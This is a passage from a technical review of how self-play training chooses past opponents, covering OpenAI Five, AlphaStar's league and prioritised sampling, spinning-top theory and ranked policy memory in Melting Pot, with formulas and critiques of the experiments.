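If the learner beats C, the drop is 0.01/(3 × 0.1) = 0.0333. C's score becomes about −1.83, and its chance of being drawn falls from 10% to 9.7%. C loses six times as many points per defeat as A but plays one-sixth as often, so if the learner always beats all three, their scores fall at the same average rate and the probabilities stay roughly the same. If the learner beats A only half the time, A's score falls half as fast and A gradually becomes more likely to be drawn. A fourth policy would start with A's score of 0, and the probabilities would become 37.5% each for A and the new policy, 18.75% for B and 6.25% for C.

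The scores change slowly. The gap between a policy that always loses to the learner and one that always wins grows by $\eta/N$ per pool game. It reaches 1 after 100 pool games per stored policy. For a pool of 1,000 policies, that is 100,000 pool games, or half a million training games in all.

The rule is less steady for rarely drawn policies. In the same pool of 1,000, a policy with a one-in-100,000 chance of being drawn loses a full point after a single defeat, which cuts its chance by almost two-thirds. Scores also never rise, so if the learner forgets how to beat an old policy, that policy regains its share only gradually, as the other policies' scores fall.

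### Which old policies the program drew

OpenAI charted the distribution of past opponents at several points early in training. When the agent was improving fast, the probabilities dropped steeply from recent versions to older ones, because the agent had learned to beat the older versions and their scores had fallen. When progress was slower, the probabilities dropped more gradually, and much older versions still appeared. Later in the charted period, the distribution covered many more past versions, which OpenAI took as a sign that progress had slowed after an initial warm-up.

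Part of this widening may come from the update rule, which divides by $N$. As the pool grows, each game moves the scores less on average, so old policies take longer to fade even if the learner keeps improving at the same pace.

Still, the scores avoid a weakness of δ-limit uniform sampling, in which old policies all but disappear from a large pool. In Dota 2, an old policy could stay in use as long as it kept winning.

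### What OpenAI Five achieved, and the missing experiment

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. The matches used a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. Hand-written scripts handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

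OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. This figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, but without them it would be 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Four days of public play is a useful test of robustness, but a weaker one than training an opponent specifically to find flaws, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues later did against KataGo.

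None of the published experiments isolates the effect of the 20% share of past opponents. The hyperparameter table in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the same figure for the original run, for Rerun and for the baseline of the smaller experiments. OpenAI varied the batch size, the age and reuse of training data, the time horizon for rewards and the amount of exploration, but not this share. According to the paper, experiments were too expensive to test every detail, and OpenAI settled many of them "for historical reasons" or after preliminary trials. Training also randomised the heroes and the items they bought, which may have contributed to the system's robustness. The results show that training with an 80/20 mixture can produce a superhuman agent, but 5%, 50% or no past opponents might have worked as well.

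McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) ran the nearest thing to the missing experiment in *FootsiesGym*. They trained agents for Footsies, a small fighting game in which two characters manoeuvre for an opening and a single special attack can win the round. One agent played 80% of its games against its current policy and 20% against a pool of up to 16 checkpoints, favouring those that beat it most often. Another used the same listed training settings but no pool. They trained each kind of agent five times, for 25 million steps per run.

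The agents with a pool did better on average over 2,400 games between the two kinds. McDonald and colleagues then trained fresh opponents to beat each finished agent. These opponents did about equally well against both kinds, with no statistically significant difference. In this game, the pool seems to have made agents stronger against other trained agents without making them measurably harder to exploit. The researchers caution that they tuned their methods only lightly, and they make no definitive claim about which is better. With five runs per method, they could also have missed a modest difference in exploitability.

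### Why the method is called heuristic

*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of mixture *heuristic fictitious self-play*, citing OpenAI's Dota 2 paper and Johannes Heinrich's 2017 doctoral thesis on self-play in games with hidden information. In its version, a baseline for experiments on the Melting Pot benchmark, agents use the latest policies with probability 0.7 and earlier ones with probability 0.3. OpenAI calls its own method "similar in spirit to fictitious play".

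The method is heuristic because it drops the parts of fictitious play that the convergence proofs depend on. As in δ-uniform self-play, the learner takes gradient steps instead of computing best responses, and the developer keeps the latest policy instead of the average. The method also does not weight past policies equally, since the newest policy is the opponent in a fixed majority of the games. Those proofs therefore do not cover it, as they do the full-width method of Heinrich and colleagues, and only experiments can show how well it works.

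In rock-paper-scissors, training can keep cycling despite old policies in the mixture, even with perfect best responses. Suppose the newest policy always plays rock and makes up 80% of the mixture. Paper then earns at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game, whatever the old policies do, while rock earns at most 0.2 and scissors at most −0.6. The best response is therefore paper. The next is scissors, then rock, and the cycle continues just as it would without the old policies. The same happens with any share above two-thirds for the newest policy.

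Old policies have more influence in a larger game. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner must use the same choice against every opponent in the mixture, so the best choice depends mainly on the majority of opponents. In Dota 2, an old strategy leads to different situations from the newest one, and the network retains information about earlier events in the game. It can learn a reply to the old strategy without giving up its reply to the new one, so even a few games against old opponents may preserve a skill that would otherwise fade. This is a plausible reason for the 20%, but it applies only where the learner can tell its opponents apart in time to respond.

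### Fixed mixtures in 2026

The same basic rule remains in use, often without the quality scores. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* trains simulated robots in sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. The aim is to teach them a small set of movements that a person can later trigger with buttons. With $K$ checkpoints in the pool, the probability of drawing checkpoint $k$ is

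$$\rho_K(k) = \begin{cases} p, & k = K \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-p}{K-1}, & 1 \le k < K \end{cases}$$

The newest checkpoint gets probability $p$, and the others share the rest equally. In sumo, training saves a checkpoint every 2,000 updates, so the pool holds about 35 after 70,000 updates. With $p = 0.6$, each older checkpoint gets about 1.2% of the games, compared with 2.9% under uniform sampling.

The researchers also use frozen opponents to keep learning stable, because a copy of the current policy would change with every update. To save memory, they divide 4,096 parallel games into a few groups (ten in most tasks). All the games in a group share one opponent, and the program draws a new one every 200 updates.

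The final policies show little sign of forgetting. The researchers trained three agents per game and played the final policies against their earlier checkpoints, with 1,000 games per pairing. On average, the final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since draws count in the final policy's favour. The result in boxing is stronger, where the win rate was above 80% against every checkpoint except the final policy itself.

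These results do not show how much the pool contributed, because the paper does not compare different values of $p$ or pool sizes and includes no run without a pool. The value of $p$ used for boxing is also uncertain. The main text gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for all experiments, but the hyperparameter table lists 0.3 for boxing. If the table is right, the boxing result, which is the clearest, came from training mostly against older opponents.

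*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) reports a before-and-after comparison for Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with the lowest total from partly hidden cards. The agents use a learned model of the game to search ahead before each move. They practise against six hand-written opponents and in self-play, where they face the current policy 70% of the time and a past policy drawn uniformly at random the other 30%. Haile states that this mixture prevents the collapse and oscillation that come from training only against the latest policy.

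In early experiments, the agents' win rates against the hand-written opponents swung between 25% and 87.5% from one evaluation to the next. Haile then introduced the pool and reports that the instability disappeared. In the new runs, the standard deviation across evaluations was about 7 percentage points, but win rates still ranged from 31% to 60% for one type of agent and from 53% to 83% for the other. Some of that spread may reflect improvement during training.

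Haile introduced the pool alongside two other changes. The number of self-play games per iteration rose from 4 to 32, and the search before each move grew from 200 simulations to 600 during training. Playing eight times as many games could have steadied the results on its own, by making each update less dependent on a few lucky or unlucky deals. Haile's discussion mostly emphasizes this increase in data. Without a run that used 32 games per iteration and no pool, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the pool.

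## Sampling the past policies that are hardest to beat: StarCraft II

OpenAI Five's quality scores were slow to reflect how difficult old opponents were. DeepMind's AlphaStar measured difficulty more directly, by tracking how often the learner beat each stored policy, and chose opponents accordingly. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight, seeing only what is near their own units. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings.

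Many StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles, so Vinyals and colleagues wanted to include old policies as training opponents. But sampling them uniformly wasted many games on policies that the learner already beat almost every time. Their alternative, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, gives more games to the stored policies that the learner still struggles to beat.

### From win rates to sampling probabilities

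Let $x_B$ be the probability that the learner beats stored policy $B$. The program draws $B$ from the pool with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all policies in the pool and $f$ is one of two weightings:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

Suppose the pool holds three policies, which the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p = 2$, the first weighting gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the hardest policy to beat gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games.

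| Learner's win rate | Uniform | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The exponent $p$ sets how strongly the program favours hard opponents. With $p = 1$ the shares would be 7%, 36% and 57%, and with a very large $p$ nearly every game would be against the hardest policy.

By default, AlphaStar weighted each opponent by $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the learner's probability of beating it. Under this weighting, a weak learner would spend most of its time losing to much stronger opponents, so Vinyals and colleagues switched to $x(1-x)$ for such learners. This weight is highest for an even match. It is also the variance of a win-or-loss result, so it favours the games whose outcome is hardest to predict. A policy that the learner beats 90% of the time gets the same weight as one that beats the learner 90% of the time.

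The default weighting matters most when the pool contains a rare but effective counter-strategy. For example, a learner might win 90% of its games against each of 99 policies in a pool, but only 10% against the hundredth. Under uniform sampling, the hundredth policy appears in 1% of games. Raising the win rate against it from 10% to 60% would add half a percentage point to the learner's average, so the average would fall if the same change lowered the win rate against each of the others by even one point. With $(1-x)^2$, the hundredth policy appears in 45% of games, and the same improvement adds about 22 points to the learner's average over the mixture it now faces. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one.

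The shares also change with the learner's win rate. Once the learner wins half its games against the troublesome policy, that policy's share drops to 20%, and at a 90% win rate it drops to 1%, like the rest. If the learner later forgets how to beat it, the share rises again when the measured win rate falls.

This sampling method relies on up-to-date win rates. A policy that the learner always beats has zero weight under $(1-x)^p$, so the learner plays no training games against it, and those games would never show that the learner had forgotten how to beat it. AlphaStar therefore ran separate evaluation games throughout training. Later implementations often set a small minimum weight instead.

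The convergence guarantee of fictitious play does not extend to prioritising hard opponents, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the pool contains all three signs and the learner currently plays paper. Counting a draw as half a win, the weighting $(1-x)^2$ gives 80% of the games to scissors, 20% to paper and none to rock, so the best response is rock. Once the learner switches to rock, the weights favour paper, the best response becomes scissors, and the learner keeps cycling. Under uniform sampling from the same pool, it would have no reason to leave any policy. An even mixture of the three signs is still a resting point under the prioritised rule, because it wins equally often against every member of the pool, but a learner that always jumps to a best response never reaches it.

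### The league

AlphaStar trained twelve agents at once, and all added checkpoints to a shared pool called the league. Three were *main agents*, one per race, and these became the final product. Three *main exploiters* were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Six *league exploiters* were trained to find strategies that no policy in the pool could counter. The three types used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their opponents, when they saved checkpoints, and whether they were ever reset.

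| Agent type | Opponents | Saves a checkpoint | Starts over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% the whole pool, prioritised; 15% past main exploiters and main-agent checkpoints it can no longer beat, prioritised | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents; while it wins under 20% of games, half its games are against their checkpoints, weighted by $x(1-x)$ | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every checkpoint |
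| League exploiter | The whole pool, prioritised | After beating every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With probability 25% after a checkpoint |

If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% goes to the current main agents instead. The newest policies therefore make up 35% to 50% of its opponents, compared with 80% in OpenAI Five.

When an exploiter starts over, it returns to a network that Vinyals and colleagues trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded matches. From there it can quickly find a different specialised strategy. The strategy need not be sound, since its purpose is to give the main agents something new to defend against.

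Exploiters supplied most of the circular relationships in the pool. For the Protoss agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted the trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. They found around 3,000,000 involving at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Nine of the twelve training agents were exploiters, which explains only part of this 15,000-fold gap. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a pool of main-agent checkpoints alone would have contained few cycles. But the main agents may have improved so steadily because they trained against exploiters, so the count does not show what their history would have looked like without exploiters.

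This variety took a lot of computation. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the league grew to almost 900 checkpoints. Later programs for other games reached superhuman strength without a league.

### Comparing the sampling rules

Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out what each part of the method contributed. They used one map, with Protoss against Protoss and a limit of 10 billion steps. In runs without exploiters, they compared current-policy self-play, uniform sampling of past policies, prioritised sampling, and an even split between prioritised sampling and self-play.

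They measured strength as an Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. The set contained 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. They again measured forgetting as each agent's average worst win rate against its own past versions.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against own past |
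|---|---|---|
| Past policies, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past policies, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Newest policy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half prioritised, half newest | 1,540 | 71% |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from including past policies, and prioritising the hard ones added only one percentage point. Prioritising improved strength more clearly, by 130 rating points over uniform sampling. In a more detailed analysis, Vinyals and colleagues also found that prioritised sampling produced a stronger and less exploitable set of policies than uniform sampling.

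Current-policy self-play came last on forgetting but a close second on strength, because strength was rated against a fixed and varied set of opponents, and an agent with better general skills does better against nearly all of them. Self-play builds such skills quickly because every game is against an opponent of the learner's own level. An agent that samples its whole history uses part of a limited training budget on opponents that are now too weak to teach it much. Prioritised sampling wastes fewer games, but its opponents are still frozen copies from earlier in training.

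The forgetting measure is an agent's worst result against any of its own ancestors. A slow learner can do well on it because its ancestors are weak too. Forgetting how to beat just one old strategy can give a fast learner a bad score, even though it barely affects the agent's rating. The self-play agent's worst result averaged 46%, only slightly below even, so its forgetting was mild.

The half-and-half mixture had the best result on both measures, but it was only 21 points stronger than self-play, equivalent to winning about 52% of games. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, but these are little help in estimating how much a second training run would have changed it. There is solid evidence that mixing in past policies greatly reduced forgetting, with no visible loss of strength.

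Adding exploiters had a much larger effect on strength:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column shows how well each league does when both sides choose the best mixture of their own policies, the same kind of comparison that Hernandez and colleagues made for repeated rock-paper-scissors. Exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points in all, more than twice the gain from replacing uniform with prioritised sampling. The true effect may be smaller, because 20 of the test agents were league exploiters. Still, the results suggest that the pool's contents matter at least as much as the sampling method.

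### How many different policies are enough

The spinning-top model of Czarnecki and colleagues gives a theoretical reason for such a varied pool. The model's layers are widest at an intermediate level of skill. To guarantee progress, the pool must be large enough to cover the layers that training must pass through.

The required pool size depends on where training starts. If all the initial policies are below the widest layer, the pool must be at least as large as that layer. If at least one starts above it, the pool need only be as large as the lowest layer its members occupy.

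In StarCraft, the widest part of the spinning top contains far too many policies to cover. Extending their proof about Go, Czarnecki and colleagues show that in ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, players can send each other at least 36,000 bits of information while either side can still win. This implies a cycle of at least $2^{36000}$ policies. Players can send 5.58 bits in tic-tac-toe, enough for a cycle of 47 policies, but none in rock-paper-scissors, because the only move decides the result.

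No pool could hold $2^{36000}$ policies, so a practical method has to avoid most of them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating humans does this by starting training at a higher skill level, where the spinning top is narrower. Consistent with this, AlphaStar's imitation network ranked above 84% of human players before any self-play. In the small-scale experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method and 418 for the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. But human data also helps in a simpler way, by showing the agent long sequences of useful actions that random exploration would almost never find, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

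Real games do not divide neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also define a looser grouping, the *Nash cluster*. They compute an equilibrium among all the policies under study and put every policy it uses into the top cluster. They then remove those policies and repeat this on the rest until none are left. If a pool contains a complete cluster, any policy that beats every member of the pool must come from a higher cluster.

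A small invented game shows why a complete cluster helps. It has three novices, who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and three experts, who make the same choices but beat every novice. The novices form one cluster and the experts another. Suppose training repeatedly replaces the oldest policy in the pool with the weakest policy that beats the pool on average.

- With novice rock and novice paper in the pool, novice paper qualifies, since it beats rock and draws with itself. The pool becomes two papers, then paper and scissors, then two scissors, and so on without end.
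- With all three novices in the pool, every novice averages exactly zero. Only an expert qualifies, so training has to move up.

Czarnecki and colleagues ran this replacement procedure on nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft. For most games, they generated about 1,000 policies from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. The StarCraft policies came from AlphaStar's training. Training with small pools got stuck in cycles, but it reached higher skill before getting stuck as the pools grew. Beyond a critical pool size, it reached the best available policy in almost every case.

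Three artificial games behaved differently, and a bigger pool did not always help. In a purely transitive game, a pool of one was enough. In the purely cyclic Disc game, no pool size stopped the cycling. In Blotto, where players divide a force among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing with skill, so stronger players need more variety instead of less.

The critical size is also hard to predict. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the test with real chess data and found that the smallest pool that worked did not always match the size of the largest Nash cluster. One reason is that a pool that covers one cluster may not cover the next. Another is that a higher Nash cluster beats a lower one only as a group, so its individual members can still lose to policies below them. Czarnecki and colleagues note that there is no simple way to find the widest layer of a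 full-sized game without searching the entire game tree, which would solve the game.

The theory helps explain the choice of $(1-x)^p$. Its guarantee requires each new policy to beat every member of the pool, while uniform sampling rewards a good average result. Sampling mostly the opponents that still beat the learner pushes it towards beating the whole pool, but does not ensure that it will, or that the pool contains a complete cluster.

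### Tests in LaserTag and a card game

Two later studies used prioritised sampling at a much smaller scale. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a software library for ordering training tasks, compared current-policy, uniform and prioritised sampling in LaserTag, a simple competitive game. The prioritised version used $(1-x)^p$ with $p = 2$, estimated win rates from recent games, and included a small constant to smooth the probabilities. After about 65.5 million steps, the three methods did equally well against an opponent that moved at random.

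This result is only weak evidence that the sampling rule does not matter. The program saved a checkpoint every 800 updates in a run of 4,000, so the pool held only a few policies. Testing against a random opponent also cannot show whether an agent has forgotten how to counter a skilled strategy. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that agents may need to train longer before past opponents show any benefit.

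The other study is about Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents under five recipes, with 1.25 million games per run. The program chose an opponent and kept it for 64 games. It made 70% of these choices by weighting opponents by $x(1-x)$, with a minimum weight of 0.01, and the other 30% uniformly. The pools began with fixed opponents, such as agents trained by other algorithms and a rule-based player. Every 10,000 games, the program added a copy of the learner, so past versions gradually came to outnumber the fixed opponents in most pools.

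The weighting was meant to produce even matches, but in five of the runs the learners still won between 66% and 82% of their games late in training. Part of this advantage came from always moving first, which wins about 63% of games between evenly trained agents. The rest came from the pool, because a learner that has become stronger than its old copies and the fixed opponents has few even matches available under any sampling rule.

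Two of the recipes differed in only one setting. The baseline let the program choose from the whole pool every time, while the variant restricted 40% of its choices to the fixed opponents. The 20 best agents from all five recipes first played one another in a playoff. Ananda Kumar then tested them against two large language models, a random player and the rule-based player.

| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against the rule-based player | Average playoff rank (of 20) |
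|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| More games against fixed opponents | 7.3% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Best recipe in the playoff | 11.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The variant was the strongest of the five recipes against every outside opponent, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar's explanation is that agents trained mostly against copies of themselves learn to beat strong players that play like them, while agents that keep meeting fixed opponents learn to handle unfamiliar play.

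The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the rankings suggest. Each recipe used one random seed, and the variant's low rank came partly from the baseline, which also did poorly in the playoff. The random and rule-based players belonged to the training pool, so only the language models were new opponents. The setting changed which opponents the learner met but not how the program ranked them by difficulty, so the experiment does not compare $x(1-x)$ with another weighting.

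An agent could have both kinds of strength. The playoff champion won all 19 of its match-ups and beat the language models in 92.2% of games. The best agents of the variant beat them in 92.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The tournament did reproduce AlphaStar's split between average strength and consistency. In a larger round robin with 50 agents, one baseline agent won the most games overall but lost its match-ups with 11 of its 49 opponents. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The playoff champion won fewer games in total but lost only two match-ups. Among the top 20 agents in that round robin, 15% of trios beat each other in a circle, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided every match-up. Some of those circles may be due to chance, because Ananda Kumar counted even the narrowest majority of 500 games as a win, whereas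 the AlphaStar count required a win rate of at least 70%.

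## Ranked policy memory: the Melting Pot experiments

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used old policies as opponents, so an old policy was useful as long as it could still win. Qiu and colleagues instead used old policies to train agents to cope with unfamiliar players in games where players can both cooperate and compete. Their method, *ranked policy memory*, sorts stored policies by the return they earned and samples from every level of performance equally often.

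They illustrate the problem with two hunters who learn together. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and since each always has a partner who goes for the stag, both learn to go for it. One of them then hunts with a stranger who only catches hares. The trained hunter still goes for the stag and catches nothing, because it never had a reason to watch what its partner was doing. More training of the same kind may not help, because agents that learn together improve at the same pace and so mostly meet partners at their own skill level.

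### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test suite that measures how agents cope with unfamiliar agents. Developers may train their agents without limit in a *substrate*, a game world with its map, objects and rules. For testing, Melting Pot adds a *background population*, a set of agents pre-trained by reinforcement learning that the tested agents have never met. A substrate plus a background population is a *scenario*. The agents under test are the *focal* agents, and the score is their average return, excluding the background population's returns.

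Leibo and colleagues give a stranger a habit by rewarding it for chosen events in the game instead of its score. They can also chain simple habits together with a little code. One stranger, for example, cleans a polluted river only if other players are cleaning too. In some scenarios the strangers are a minority that could disrupt the focal agents' cooperation. In others they are the majority, and the focal agents have to work out the local customs and follow them.

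The original Melting Pot suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou and Vezhnevets, 2022) expanded it and added support for players with different roles. The new version has 50 environments and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), a paper introducing a software framework for training groups of agents.

The first experiments on Melting Pot showed that agents can do well in training but poorly in tests with strangers. Leibo and colleagues compared ordinary agents with "prosocial" ones, which learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. In a stag-hunting game, two types of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their ordinary counterparts, but scored closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them. To do well in a test scenario, agents need to have met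 behaviour like the strangers' during training. Ranked policy memory tries to supply that behaviour using earlier policies from the same training run.

### Filing policies by return and drawing them by rank

The method adds a memory to an ordinary training loop:

1. After each update, the program measures the current policies' return in the substrate and stores a copy of them under the *rank*, or band of returns, that this return falls into.
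2. Before each game, with probability $p = 0.5$, it replaces the policies of all $N$ agents with stored ones. Otherwise, all agents use the current policy.
3. To choose the replacements, it draws $N$ ranks at random, with repeats allowed, and then one policy at random from each of those ranks.
4. The agents play, and the current policy learns from the recorded game.

Qiu and colleagues trained the agents with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Its value network takes every agent's observations and actions as input, but only during training. All agents share one policy network.

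The width of a rank is $\psi$. The paper gives this formula for the lower edge $\kappa$ of the rank that holds return $R$:

$$\kappa = \begin{cases} \lfloor R/\psi \rfloor \cdot \mathbf{1}\{R \bmod \psi \neq 0\} \cdot \psi, & R \ge 0 \\ \lfloor R/\psi \rfloor \cdot \psi, & R < 0 \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ means rounding down, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\psi = 5$, a return of 12 correctly goes into the rank that starts at 10. But a return of exactly 10 goes into the rank that starts at 0, because the condition fails and the product is zero. The same happens to every positive multiple of $\psi$. This is probably a mistake in the formula, since the text describes a rank as covering returns from $\kappa$ up to $\kappa + \psi$, and rounding down alone achieves that. If the code contains the same error, it would put some good policies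 among the worst.

The first version of the paper also calls $\psi$ an integer, although the best values were 0.01 for one game and 0.02 for another. Qiu's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Complex Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), which has a chapter on the published method, corrects this by allowing fractions.

To see what difference ranks make, suppose a memory holds 1,000 policies in 20 ranks. The lowest rank has 600 of them because learning was slow at first, and the highest has only four.

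| | Uniform sampling | Ranked sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given player comes from the lowest rank | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that a given player comes from the highest rank | 0.4% | 5% |
| Average number of lowest-rank players in a game of eight | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Games of eight with at least one highest-rank player | 3% | 34% |

Under uniform sampling, the players in most games are largely beginners. Ranked sampling produces mixed groups, in which a skilled player may have to deal with several mediocre ones and a beginner. Unlike a window of recent checkpoints, it also keeps the early policies.

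Ranked sampling also gives a lot of weight to rare results. If one lucky game puts a mediocre policy in a rank of its own, that policy fills 5% of all places. Ranked sampling is the same as uniform sampling if a single rank covers every return, or if the ranks are so narrow that each holds one policy. Ranks therefore make a difference only at widths between these extremes, and the useful range depends on how returns are spread in each game.

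### Six games and their strangers

Qiu and colleagues trained agents in six substrates and tested them in one scenario from each. Five of the substrates turn a classic matrix game into a small video game. Players collect coloured resources that stand for actions, and when one player zaps another, a payoff table determines both players' rewards. The more resources of one colour a player has collected, the more weight the matching action gets. In Stag Hunt, for example, a player with three "stag" items and one "hare" item plays stag with weight 3/4. Stag earns 4 against stag and nothing against hare, while hare always earns 2. Against a pure stag player, this mixture therefore earns 3.5. Players see only the area around them and their own collection, so they have to infer other players' intentions from what those players pick up.

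The sixth substrate is Clean Up, in which seven players earn a point for each apple they collect. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing.

| Game | Focal agents and strangers | What the strangers do | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 and 7 | Play "dove" (yield) | Play "hawk" (exploit them) |
| Stag Hunt | 1 and 7 | Play stag | Play stag |
| Prisoners' Dilemma | 1 and 7 | Cooperate | Defect |
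| Clean Up | 3 and 4 | Always clean the river | Only collect apples |
| Pure Coordination | 7 and 1 | Prefers one of three equally valuable colours | Keep coordinating despite the stranger |
| Rational Coordination | 7 and 1 | Prefers one of three colours of different value | Coordinate, preferably on a valuable colour |

Training lasted 200 million frames. Qiu and colleagues ran ranked policy memory with three random seeds and each baseline with four. The baselines were:

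- plain MAPPO, with no past policies;
- MAA2C, a simpler relative of MAPPO;
- OPRE, which builds its policy from 16 learned components and was designed for unfamiliar co-players;
- RandNet, which randomises a layer of the network to prevent overfitting to particular images;
- heuristic fictitious self-play, the 70/30 mixture of latest and earlier policies, without ranks.

Ranked policy memory did best overall. Its clearest win was in Chicken, where heuristic fictitious self-play scored just over 20 points, RandNet scored about 15, and MAA2C and OPRE scored little more than random play. Heuristic fictitious self-play was competitive in Stag Hunt and Clean Up but did poorly in the Prisoners' Dilemma and both coordination games. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ordinary self-play with past policies does not automatically teach agents to play with unfamiliar agents.

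These six scenarios are a limited test of adaptation. In four of them, the strangers behave predictably and the best reply is a fixed habit, such as always playing hawk or never cleaning the river. An agent that ignored the strangers could still score well there if training happened to give it the right habit.

Qiu's thesis extends the test to 17 scenarios from the same six games, which makes this explanation less likely. In one new Stag Hunt scenario, the strangers all play hare, so the best reply is the opposite of the one in the original scenario. In others, strangers cooperate until a focal agent exploits them, then retaliate for the rest of the game. The thesis reports that ranked policy memory improved on MAPPO in all 17 scenarios. But it earned only about 14 points in the original Stag Hunt scenario, while an agent that Leibo and colleagues trained directly against the same strangers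 earned 65.9.

### Do the ranks themselves help?

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of the ranks by removing them and sampling stored policies uniformly. This is a cleaner test than the comparison with heuristic fictitious self-play, where the two methods also use old policies in different proportions. In Pure Coordination, the average return was 0.76 with ranks and 0.22 without. The relative difference was much smaller in the Prisoners' Dilemma, where the average return was 10.56 with ranks and 9.78 without.

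The thesis repeats the test in three scenarios per game. As a rough upper limit, the last column shows what an agent earned after training for 1 billion steps in the test scenario itself.

| Scenario | With ranks | Without ranks | Trained in the test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination 1 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 4.4 |
| Pure Coordination 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Pure Coordination 3 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 3.2 |
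| Prisoners' Dilemma 1 | 13.90 | 10.11 | 55.7 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma 2 | 19.60 | 10.41 | 60.8 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma 3 | 22.31 | 10.28 | 36.8 |

Ranks helped in every row. They helped most in the Prisoners' Dilemma scenarios where unfamiliar agents retaliate, which fits the idea that training with a mix of policies teaches agents to respond to others. But each figure averages only the last three evaluation results, and with three training runs per method, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

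In the second and third Pure Coordination scenarios, one focal agent joins seven strangers who all collect the same colour. That colour is the only difference between the two scenarios, so an agent that watched the strangers and copied them would do equally well in both. Agents trained with ranks earned three times as much with one colour as with the other, so they had probably kept a favourite colour from training.

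The choice of the width $\psi$ mattered as much as having ranks. In the first version's Prisoners' Dilemma test, the return fell from 10.56 at a width of 0.02 to 10.0 at 0.2, 6.35 at 1 and 4.24 at 5. The two largest values were clearly worse than having no ranks. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on $\psi$ and that finding a good value takes several attempts. They do not mention using separate scenarios to choose it. If they chose it by performance in the test scenarios, the comparison favours their method.

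Another result from the same experiment suggests how much chance may have contributed. Average returns in Pure Coordination stayed below 1 during training, so with a width of 1, nearly every policy should fall into the lowest rank and ranked sampling should work almost exactly like uniform sampling. Yet the agents earned 0.36 with ranked sampling at this width and 0.22 with uniform sampling. In the thesis the gap was wider, at 0.42 against 0.18. A few unusually high returns could explain the gap by forming a second rank, which would then get half the draws. If that didn't happen, chance may be why two nearly identical methods differed by about a factor of two.

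Qiu also varied the share of old policies in heuristic fictitious self-play from 0.1 to 0.9. The results depended strongly on this share, and Qiu argues that tuning it for every game is not feasible. Ranked policy memory used $p = 0.5$ throughout, but it needed its own tuning, with four different values of $\psi$ across the six games.

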